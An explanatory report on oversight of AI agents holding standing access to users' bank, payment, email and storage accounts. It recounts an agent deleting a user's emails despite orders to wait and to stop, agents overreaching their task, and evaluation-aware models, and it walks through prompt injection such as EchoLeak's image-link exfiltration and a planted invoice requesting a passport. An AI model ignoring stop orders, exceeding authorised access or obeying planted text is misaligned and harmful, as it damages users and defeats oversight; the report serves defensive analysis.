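# Standing permission for AI agents over bank, payment, email and storage accounts, and the oversight of what they do with it

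## What does a user hand over when an agent gets standing access to accounts?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a user's goal. By late 2026 the makers of the most widely used chatbots had connected them to users' accounts, including email, cloud storage and, in the United States, bank accounts. The user usually connects an account once and the connection stays open, so the agent can use it again next week or next year without another sign-in. This is convenient, but a permission granted in January cannot specify what the user will want done on a particular day in June. Oversight here means any check, by a person or by software, on whether the agent's actions match what the user wanted.

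Suppose a user has given an assistant access to their bank account, payment app, email and cloud storage. After a three-day work trip to another city, the user asks it to claim back the costs. The assistant searches the inbox for the hotel bill and train tickets and checks the amounts against the card transactions. It looks in the payment app and finds a taxi fare that the user split with a colleague. It then takes the employer's expense form from cloud storage, fills it in and emails it to the finance department.

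Each of those steps is a call to a tool, a program with defined inputs, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a message. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model receives the request with descriptions of the available tools and writes a call to one of them. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next call. This repeats until the model signals that the job is complete or reaches a maximum number of steps. Neither the user nor a programmer writes the sequence in advance.

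The assistant gets into the accounts through a standing grant, a permission that the user gives once and that covers many future actions until it expires or the user withdraws it. The grant's scope is the list of resources and operations it technically allows, such as access to every message in the mailbox and the ability to send new ones. Authority is what the user has agreed to let the assistant do. For the trip claim, the authority is much narrower than the scope and covers only reading the messages and transactions that concern the trip and sending one form to one address.

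Sending the final email is also a sensitive action, meaning an action that spends money, sends or publishes something, deletes something, changes access or is hard to undo. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* similarly lists purchases, outgoing messages, deletions and changes to sharing settings among the actions that may need extra review.

It is harder to tell what a user has authorized with an agent than with older software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, points out that a click on a button or a completed form clearly records what the user intended. An agent has to work out its instructions from a sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread. The user may not have thought about whether "the costs of the trip" include the minibar, or whether the agent may write to the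 hotel if the invoice is missing.

### Passwords, browsers and tokens

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to give it the password. The agent signs in as the user, and the service has little evidence to tell the two apart. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that many large US banks broadly cannot tell whether an agent's activity in an account is user-directed. Such a bank can block traffic that looks automated, but it cannot let the agent read the balance while refusing it a transfer, because the password allows both. To end the access, the user has to change the password and, at many services, also sign out of open sessions. Banks object to password sharing, and Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, covered one bank's warning against it. The practice persists partly because some agents depend on it. Pirch and colleagues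 note that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, needs the user's account credentials to act in outside services.

In a second method, the user keeps the password and the agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in. The agent reads the page and clicks as a person would, so its actions reach the website through the user's usual browser and session. This bypasses the API, the separate interface that services provide for programs and where they normally check what a program may do. South concludes that such agents break the existing system of authorization.

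Most of the limits therefore have to come from the agent's maker. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, a user can choose "Allow this action", which covers one step, or "Always allow actions on this site". The second option gives the agent standing permission for the whole site, and Anthropic recommends it only for sites the user completely trusts. According to Anthropic, the extension also has three general modes. The user can approve every action by hand, let an automatic check block unsafe actions or ask about them, or skip approvals altogether. Anthropic also says Claude asks before it opens a financial site. The user can cut off the agent's access by signing out of the site or removing the extension, but the site usually has no separate entry for the agent that the user could delete.

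With the third method, the user signs in on the provider's own page, or with an intermediary, and sees a screen listing what the agent's maker is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software presents with each later request. The usual standard for this is OAuth. The provider can see which company's software is calling, and can log or refuse its requests without affecting the user's own sign-in. A token may expire within the hour, but the software can often renew it without the user, which makes the grant a standing one. The user can withdraw the grant with a few clicks in the provider's settings or the agent's, without changing the password.

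Tokens are also the only one of the three methods that lets the provider restrict what an agent can see and do within an account, which it does through scopes. Google defines a scope as a string naming the app, the kind of data and the level of access, and offers developers more than a dozen for Gmail. One allows reading messages and settings, and another allows only sending. A third allows reading, composing and sending, and the widest adds permanent deletion that bypasses the trash.

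### What each account opens

The table gives the reach of an agent that could do everything its user can do. Token access often allows less.

| Account | What reading reveals | What writing makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Balances, salary, rent, where the user shops, which clinics the user pays | Transfers, bill payments, new payees |
| Payment app | Whom the user pays and how often, linked cards | Sending or requesting money, buying goods |
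| Email | Private correspondence, receipts, travel plans, reset links and login codes | Messages in the user's name, deletions, filters that hide incoming mail |
| Cloud storage | Contracts, tax returns, passport scans, files that other people have shared | Edits, deletions, opening a folder to outsiders |

Official connections are most restricted for bank accounts. Anthropic began rolling out a bank link for US subscribers on 5 November 2026. It runs through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and the user signs in inside Plaid, so Claude never receives the password. *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026) lists what Claude can see: the bank's name, the account's name and type, the last four digits of its number, balances, credit limits and up to 24 months of transactions. Claude cannot see investment holdings or loan terms, and it cannot move money.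 ChatGPT's equivalent feature can also show investments, and a credit report if the user connects one separately, but according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, it cannot move money, pay bills or change account settings.

Read-only access prevents the worst outcome, an unwanted transfer, but does little for privacy. An agent filing a claim for a trip needs only a few days of transactions on one card. Its access may expose two years of them, which show a good deal about the user's health, habits and relationships.

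Email deserves more caution than the bank account because other services send password resets and login codes to the inbox. Suppose the user has connected only email, so that the assistant can find hotel bills. If the assistant can also open web pages, it could go to the storage provider's sign-in page, click "forgot password", follow the emailed link and set a new password. It would then have full control of the storage account, although the user only gave it permission to read email. Gmail's scope for reading messages includes the body, where the reset link is. A narrower scope exposes only labels and headers, but some services put the login code in the subject line, which is a header.

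Resetting an account's password through email does not always work. Many banks also require a code from the user's phone or a confirmation in the bank's app, and an agent with only a mailbox tool cannot open the reset link. But an agent with write access to email could make a successful reset harder to notice by moving the "your password has changed" notice to the trash before the user sees it. An agent can also work in the mailbox while the user is away. OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that start automatically when a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account.

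### What ChatGPT and Claude ask for

Someone who connects Gmail to ChatGPT so that it can look for receipts also lets it send email. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) found that OpenAI requests the gmail.modify permission, which covers reading, composing and sending and excludes only immediate permanent deletion. OpenAI also requests more than read access to the calendar. Google's consent screen has separate boxes, but users must approve every permission for each app they connect. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who see an error at this point to go back and choose "Select all". They can still choose to connect fewer Google apps.

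ChatGPT has a second layer of settings that control when it asks the user for permission. They run from "Always ask", where it checks even before reading, through two intermediate levels to "Allow all actions", which is available only for some apps and accounts. These settings do not change what Google has granted, and OpenAI warns that changing them does not revoke access at the provider. If a user picks "Always ask", a token that can send mail still exists, and the user relies on OpenAI's software to prevent its use without approval.

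Claude's Google connectors follow a similar pattern. They can send and forward email, and they can share, move and trash files in cloud storage. TechRadar quotes Anthropic's assurance that Claude "mirrors your existing permissions", meaning it can't open files the user can't. This is a weak limit, because the user can open everything in the account, including whatever colleagues and relatives have shared. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* notes that Claude asks before each of these file actions by default. In the connectors' Auto mode, however, actions can run without asking the user unless an automated check flags them or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic concedes that the check can miss risky actions.

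Disconnecting an account ends the agent's access but does not immediately erase the data it has already obtained. When a user removes a bank link from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced account data within 30 days, but anything the agent has repeated in a conversation stays there until the user deletes it too.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Access this wide goes against least privilege, a computer security principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program should have only the access its current job needs. For the trip claim, that would be a handful of emails, a few days of card transactions, one taxi payment, the expense form and permission to send one message to the finance department.

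A standing grant cannot be limited to one task, because the user gives it before the task exists. It has to cover every task that might come up, which is why South finds advance authorization of flexible agents at odds with the principle of least privilege. The available scopes are also too broad. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that will do, but Gmail's scopes only separate operations, such as reading and sending, and cannot limit an agent to messages from one hotel or from last week. One proposed remedy is to issue tokens that each cover a single task.

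The way services check permission is also a problem. When the assistant asks to open a file, it names the file and presents its token. The storage service checks whether the token covers files, but not which job the request is for. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program's permissions apply to everything it does, and it only has to name an object and an operation for the request to succeed. Most computer systems work this way. A program on a laptop, for example, generally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it.

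*The Confused Deputy*, by the systems architect Norm Hardy, describes what went wrong with a program's file permissions at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

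No component had malfunctioned. The compiler had the right to access the billing file and the customer did not, but the compiler had no way to detect that it was using its own right on the customer's behalf. Hardy calls it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it properly holds. He found the obvious fixes unsatisfactory. A list of forbidden file names would need an update with every new sensitive file, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". He came to favour capabilities. Under this approach, whoever wants the output written hands over a single object that both identifies the file and carries permission to write to it, so a customer without permission for the billing file would have nothing to hand over.

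An agent with a standing grant is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. Suppose the hotel's email contains the bill and a line asking for a copy of the guest's passport. The hotel can't access the user's cloud storage, but the assistant can. If the assistant treats the line as part of its job, the storage service will deliver the scan and the email service will send it. The compiler could not keep its two sources of authority apart, and current agents have a related weakness. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar systems all put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context.

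The compiler had fixed code, so a programmer could in principle have listed every occasion on which it wrote a file. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and it can go beyond the job even when no outsider is involved. While looking for the train ticket, the assistant might open a letter from the user's doctor because the dates match, or attach the full bank statement to the claim because that is quicker than cutting out four lines. Both actions are overreach, because they are within the agent's scope but go beyond what the task called for. The token that Google or a bank checks contains the agent's scope, which is what it can do, but not its authority, which is what it may do.

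## How does an agent that has permission still do harm?

A service that checks only whether a request falls within an agent's permissions will carry out harmful requests as well as useful ones, so an agent can do damage without breaking into anything. It may misjudge what the user wants, or follow an instruction that a stranger has planted in a message. It may also combine access to accounts that would each be fairly safe on their own.

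### Misjudging the task

The shared taxi shows how a misreading becomes an unwanted action. In the payment app, the assistant finds that the user paid $60 for the ride, with a note saying that a colleague would cover half. The colleague has since repaid the $30 in cash, which the app has no record of. The assistant puts the user's own $30 on the expense form. It then sends the colleague a payment request for the other $30, because the user asked it to claim back the costs of the trip and that half looks unpaid. The assistant's token covers requesting money, so the app delivers the request, and the colleague gets a bill in the user's name for a debt they have already settled.

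The user's words allow that reading, although the user meant only the employer. More careful wording would have prevented this error, but nobody can foresee every misreading. Telling the agent to ask before it acts is a more general protection.

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot of the chat shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its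 list of messages to keep. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue had tried the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the order to wait. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* points out that she had given the order only in the chat, which compaction compresses.

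She was not certain that compaction fully explained what the agent did. Before the incident, she had removed every line she could find in its instruction files that told it to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed one. Compaction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she ordered it to stop, because those orders came later.

An experiment modelled on her case supports the main part of her account. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, although the scripted message that restarted it only told it to continue. The compaction summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%),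 compared with two of the 25 sessions where the rule survived. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found much the same across seven models. In 38% of sessions the agent broke a rule that compaction had dropped, and in none did it break a rule that survived.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even when the rule was repeated straight after compaction. One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In one session reproduced in the paper, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

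Compaction summaries tend to keep the goal, the progress and the next step, so they can lose an instruction like "ask me first". *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models with the largest context windows. A developer who watches only those scores could therefore miss the problem, and a user who tries an agent on a small account may never trigger it.

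Wang and colleagues propose keeping the user's rules in a separate list and adding it back after each compaction. This preserved more than 90% of the rules, while ordinary compaction preserved 17% on average. But the model still has to follow them. Yue's mail service had no record of her rule, so it could not enforce it. If the agent's token had not included permission to delete or trash mail, the service would have blocked the deletions whatever the summary contained.

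### Following a stranger's instructions

In a prompt injection, an agent treats text in a web page, message or file as an instruction. For example, a stranger could email the user a plausible bill with the subject "Your hotel invoice" and a line saying that expense claims now require a copy of the traveller's passport, sent to a "claims desk" at an address the stranger controls.

When the assistant searches the inbox for hotel bills, it finds both the real invoice and the false one, and the text of both enters the model's context along with the user's request. The model treats the line about the passport as part of the task and sends the scan, even though the user has not clicked on anything.

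Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The research group Aim Labs demonstrated that an outsider could make it leak internal data, and named the vulnerability EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account. The attacker only had to send an employee an email from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject that the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically contacted that address to load an image, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

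The email got past Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions because it never mentioned an AI and read like a note to a human colleague. According to Ravia, a company's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the leak.

Aim's parent company sold protection against such attacks and so had a commercial interest in the story, but Microsoft accepted the finding and issued a fix. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the private report to January 2025, the fix to May and the public disclosure to June. The flaw showed that an email could cause a leak in a widely used product, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

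Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. The information leaked because of how the chat window displayed pictures. An assistant with read-only access can still leak what it reads if any part of the software around it contacts outside addresses.

### How often injections succeed

Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, and newer models resist hostile text much better. AI companies publish some measurements of this resistance in system cards, documents that describe a model's safety tests at release. In a typical test, evaluators give a model a simulated job, plant hostile text where the model will read it, and count how often the model does what the attacker wanted. Some tests allow the attacker many tries, and in adaptive tests the attacker changes the text when attempts fail.

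The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude models. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from the system card of February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported the other figures, which come from the July card for Opus 5 and include results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
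| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 tries, no safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one try, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th try, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th try, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 tries | 5.5% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 tries | 2.6% |
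| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

How easily a model could be redirected depended on the setting. Opus 4.6 was never redirected in the coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, it was redirected on the first try more than one time in six. A person choosing an agent for email and banking therefore learns little from its coding result.

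Repeated tries also make an attack more likely to succeed. Within 200 tries against Opus 4.6, the success rate reached 78.6%. It would have passed 99% within 25 tries if each had carried an independent 17.8% chance, which suggests that the model failed quickly in some scenarios and resisted repeated attacks in others.

Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, which is a large improvement but doesn't prove it is immune to attack. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a model with a true failure rate of about 2% could still pass all of them, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

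Progress from one model to the next has been uneven too. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, but on coding and computer-use safety tests it fell between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026) cites figures from the same card showing that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card's reassuring headline obscured this. Simula also found comparable safety declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A commentary on a later Anthropic system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to injections has improved.

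All of these tests cover only attacks. An agent could resist every one and still bill a colleague twice or lose an instruction to wait. The tests also give the attacker a fixed number of tries, whereas an attacker can keep sending messages to a mailbox for as long as the agent has standing permission to read it. The success rate also doesn't measure how much a successful attacker could take, which depends on the accounts the user has connected.

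Models may also behave differently outside a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's general behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, reviewers using tools that read the model's internal states judged that it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. The audits were not injection tests, and the awareness might make injection scores look too good or have no effect on them.

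### Accounts that are dangerous together

The false invoice worked because one agent could read the stranger's email, open the passport scan and send a message. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He applied the term to EchoLeak, where the company's own material was sent out through the image.

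Someone reviewing the assistant's permissions one at a time would probably approve all three. The assistant has to read incoming email for the hotel bill, use cloud storage for the expense form, and send email to reach the finance department. A reviewer who asks only whether the job needs each permission will never consider that the three together could be used to send the passport to an outsider.

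Microsoft likewise argues that a workplace agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can look low-risk at each connection, yet the combination lets it link data across systems and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Microsoft advises analysing permissions together as well as role by role.

Combining access to several accounts can do harm even without an attacker. Suppose the card record shows a pharmacy payment during the trip but not what was bought, and an email from the pharmacy names the medicine. The assistant matches the two by amount, decides the purchase was a trip expense, and adds it to the claim with a description that names the medicine. The finance department now knows about a medical condition that the bank record alone would not have revealed.

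*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) measures an agent's authority by the distance between the actions it can perform. Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree and scores the distance between any two actions as F / 2^(2D+1). D is the depth at which the two branches meet, with the top of the tree at zero, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. Under this rule, an agent has too much authority if it can perform two actions that are further apart than a set limit. Most of the theory concerns groups of agents that influence one another, but this rule also applies to a single agent.

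The formula can be applied to the four accounts by arranging them in a tree, with the user at the top, the accounts one level down, and their folders and functions below that. Opening the passport scan and sending an email meet only at the top, so D is 0. With a sensitivity of 1.75, the distance is 0.875, which is over the limit of 0.5 in Parisel's worked example. Two actions within one account meet one level lower, and the distance between them is about 0.22. An agent with access to only one account would therefore stay under the limit, while an agent with access to all four would exceed it, as expected from the argument.

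But the measure also flags harmless work and misses a real danger. Reading a card transaction and filling in the expense form also score 0.875 if both are equally sensitive, though the trip claim requires both. The measure doesn't flag email on its own, although a mailbox that the assistant can read and send from already contains all of Willison's trifecta: private messages, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Connecting cloud storage to such an agent adds passports and tax returns to the correspondence that could already leak. Parisel presents the theory as a way to find arrangements that deserve a closer look, and does not treat a high score as evidence that data will flow.

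For a household with four accounts, tracing the possible routes from private data and strangers' text to the outside world is more useful than measuring distances. The review has to look beyond the permission list, because EchoLeak's route out was not a permission. It also has to check that safeguards cover the whole route. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a system with a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages. An assistant set up this way would ask before deleting the passport scan but could email it to the "claims desk" without asking.

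## Can people supervise an agent by approving actions or setting rules in advance?

A checkpoint on outgoing messages would keep the passport scan private only if the user read the request and refused it. Such a request is an approval prompt, which pauses the agent before an action until the user allows or refuses it. Users can also set rules in advance, such as a ban on deleting anything, which the software applies without prompting them each time. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June and found that they relied more on prompts than on preset rules. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offered little transparency or control.

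### A simulated day with 18 actions

The most direct evidence on everyday tasks comes from an August 2026 experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant through one day. The assistant tidied the inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening.

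The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride and messaging a roommate. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading recent bank transactions and reading private messages.

Yan compared three permission designs, and each participant used only one:

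- In the approve-everything design, 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- In the model-review design, 44 people decided only on actions that a language model had referred to them. The model let eight actions run and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, so a person still had the last word on each of those.
- In the standing-rules design, 35 people chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for four kinds of action before the day began. The four were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five routine actions outside these categories, such as adding the trip to the calendar, ran automatically.

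| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead under all three designs, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do so by refusing everything.

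The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%. They did not reliably save time over the session, because people also spent time setting them. Yan expects the savings to add up over longer use.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. An "ask" rule blocks nothing, though it looks cautious, and it leaves the user to decide later, when the assistant is already proposing the action.

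The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "automatic" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people clicked "allow" on 133 of them. People had therefore approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

Approval rates for the two actions that read private data show the same pattern.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
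|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven overreach actions | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The last column leaves out people whose rules already allowed or blocked access, including ten who chose "never" for private information and were presumably the most cautious. Leaving them out raises the approval rate, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Across all 35 people, including the two who let the assistant read private data automatically, the assistant read the bank transactions in 17 cases (49%) and the private messages in 19 (54%). Both figures were 35% among people who had to approve every action by hand.

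Yan's data can't show why people who had written rules approved actions more often. Setting a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. They also sometimes went against preferences they had stated minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone how they would want similar actions handled. In 56 cases, a person had answered "never", set an "ask" rule for that category anyway, and then received a prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

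A "never" rule for private information would not have hindered these participants, since none of the required actions read any. They couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and in real life it would often block necessary work. For the trip claim, "never" would stop the job, while "do it automatically" would let the assistant read every card transaction it can reach. Four broad categories can't express a rule limited to the dates of the trip. Yan suggests building narrower rules from repeated decisions. After several approvals for the same recipient, the software would offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new ones.

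How much of this counts as a failure of oversight is debatable. Thirty of the 34 people who had to approve every action by hand agreed to the call to the airport, and some of them may have thought it was a good idea. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and accepts has arguably widened the assistant's authority, even though they never asked for insurance. The comparison doesn't depend on the airport call, though. Without it, approval rates were 32% for approval by hand, 40% for model review and 61% for standing rules.

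The bigger weakness is that this was a simulation, where a careless click cost the participant no money and exposed no real messages. People might be more careful with their own accounts, or less careful after months of uneventful use.

The assignment to groups was also only partly random. Yan first assigned people to all three designs at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules design alone to bring it closer in size to the others. Only 16 of the 94 participants recruited before this change had standing rules, but the gap between standing rules and approving everything was 25 points among those 94, slightly larger than in the full sample.

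A real product would also need software to work out which rule applies to which tool. Yan matched rules to tools by hand for the experiment and tested a language model at the job separately. With simulated "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The participants' rules worked without such errors, so the experiment may overstate how well standing rules would work in a real product.

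Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 36 people who oversaw an agent on programming tasks. They ran generic checks or misread the evidence, so they missed defects that produced no visible error, often while highly confident. Users' belief that they are supervising well is therefore weak evidence that they are.

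### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts. Someone who uses an agent every day may see that many in a morning, and repetition leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The largest body of data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97%.

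People can have a high approval rate even if they read every prompt carefully, because most prompts concern routine commands. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which shows that they don't accept everything on screen. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the approval rate for prompts and the rejection rate for plans don't measure the same kind of judgment.

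A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe.

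The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier had let through. In 110 sessions, about one in ten, neither would have stopped the command.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six of these commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have had little reason to care about a codebase that wasn't theirs.

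Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier could score well on that measure while blocking many harmless ones.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions points the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve by hand. It also relies on an AI model, rather than a person, to grade the harm.

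Developers also write standing rules, but theirs tend to allow too much, whereas Yan's participants kept decisions for themselves and then mostly approved what the agent proposed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which in practice allows an agent to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

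### From code to household accounts

People in Yan's approve-everything group refused about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught under 14% of dangerous commands. These results are compatible because the tasks were so different. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and seven of the 18 should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones and know enough about commands to recognize it.

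A household assistant would probably fall between the two. Its prompts could be as clear as Yan's, since "Send a $30 payment request to a colleague" needs no technical knowledge. But over months of normal use, nearly all the actions it asked about would be fine, as they are in coding, and the user would come to expect this. The decline over a session is therefore the coding result most likely to carry over. The 13.6% figure is not a good estimate of how often someone would catch a bad bank transfer.

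The classifier's 89% is even less transferable. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous in itself, but the payment request for the other half of the taxi fare looks normal and is wrong only because the colleague has already paid in cash. No reviewer can catch that from the request alone, and a user who remembers the cash has an advantage over any software.

Anthropic says its August data is specific to Claude Code, but it has since extended the mechanism to other kinds of work. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the automatic check in the browser extension now uses this mechanism by default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its results for the browser extension cover prompt injection and don't measure how often the classifier catches an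 honest misreading of an expense claim.

### What Chrome asks the user to confirm

Google takes a middle course with Gemini in Chrome, an agent that browses and clicks on the user's behalf. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a list of moments at which the agent should involve the user. It aims to ask for confirmation before:

- starting a task, when the user can review its plan
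- sending communications
- modifying the user's data
- submitting web forms
- scheduling events
- opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data

The agent may leave some steps to the user, including finalizing a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. It also needs permission before it signs in to a site using Google's password manager, which never shows it the password.

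Parts of this list are more dependable than others. The browser checks web addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, so the confirmation for those sites doesn't depend on a model's judgment (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause". Google acknowledges on its help page that Gemini might still complete a purchase without permission.

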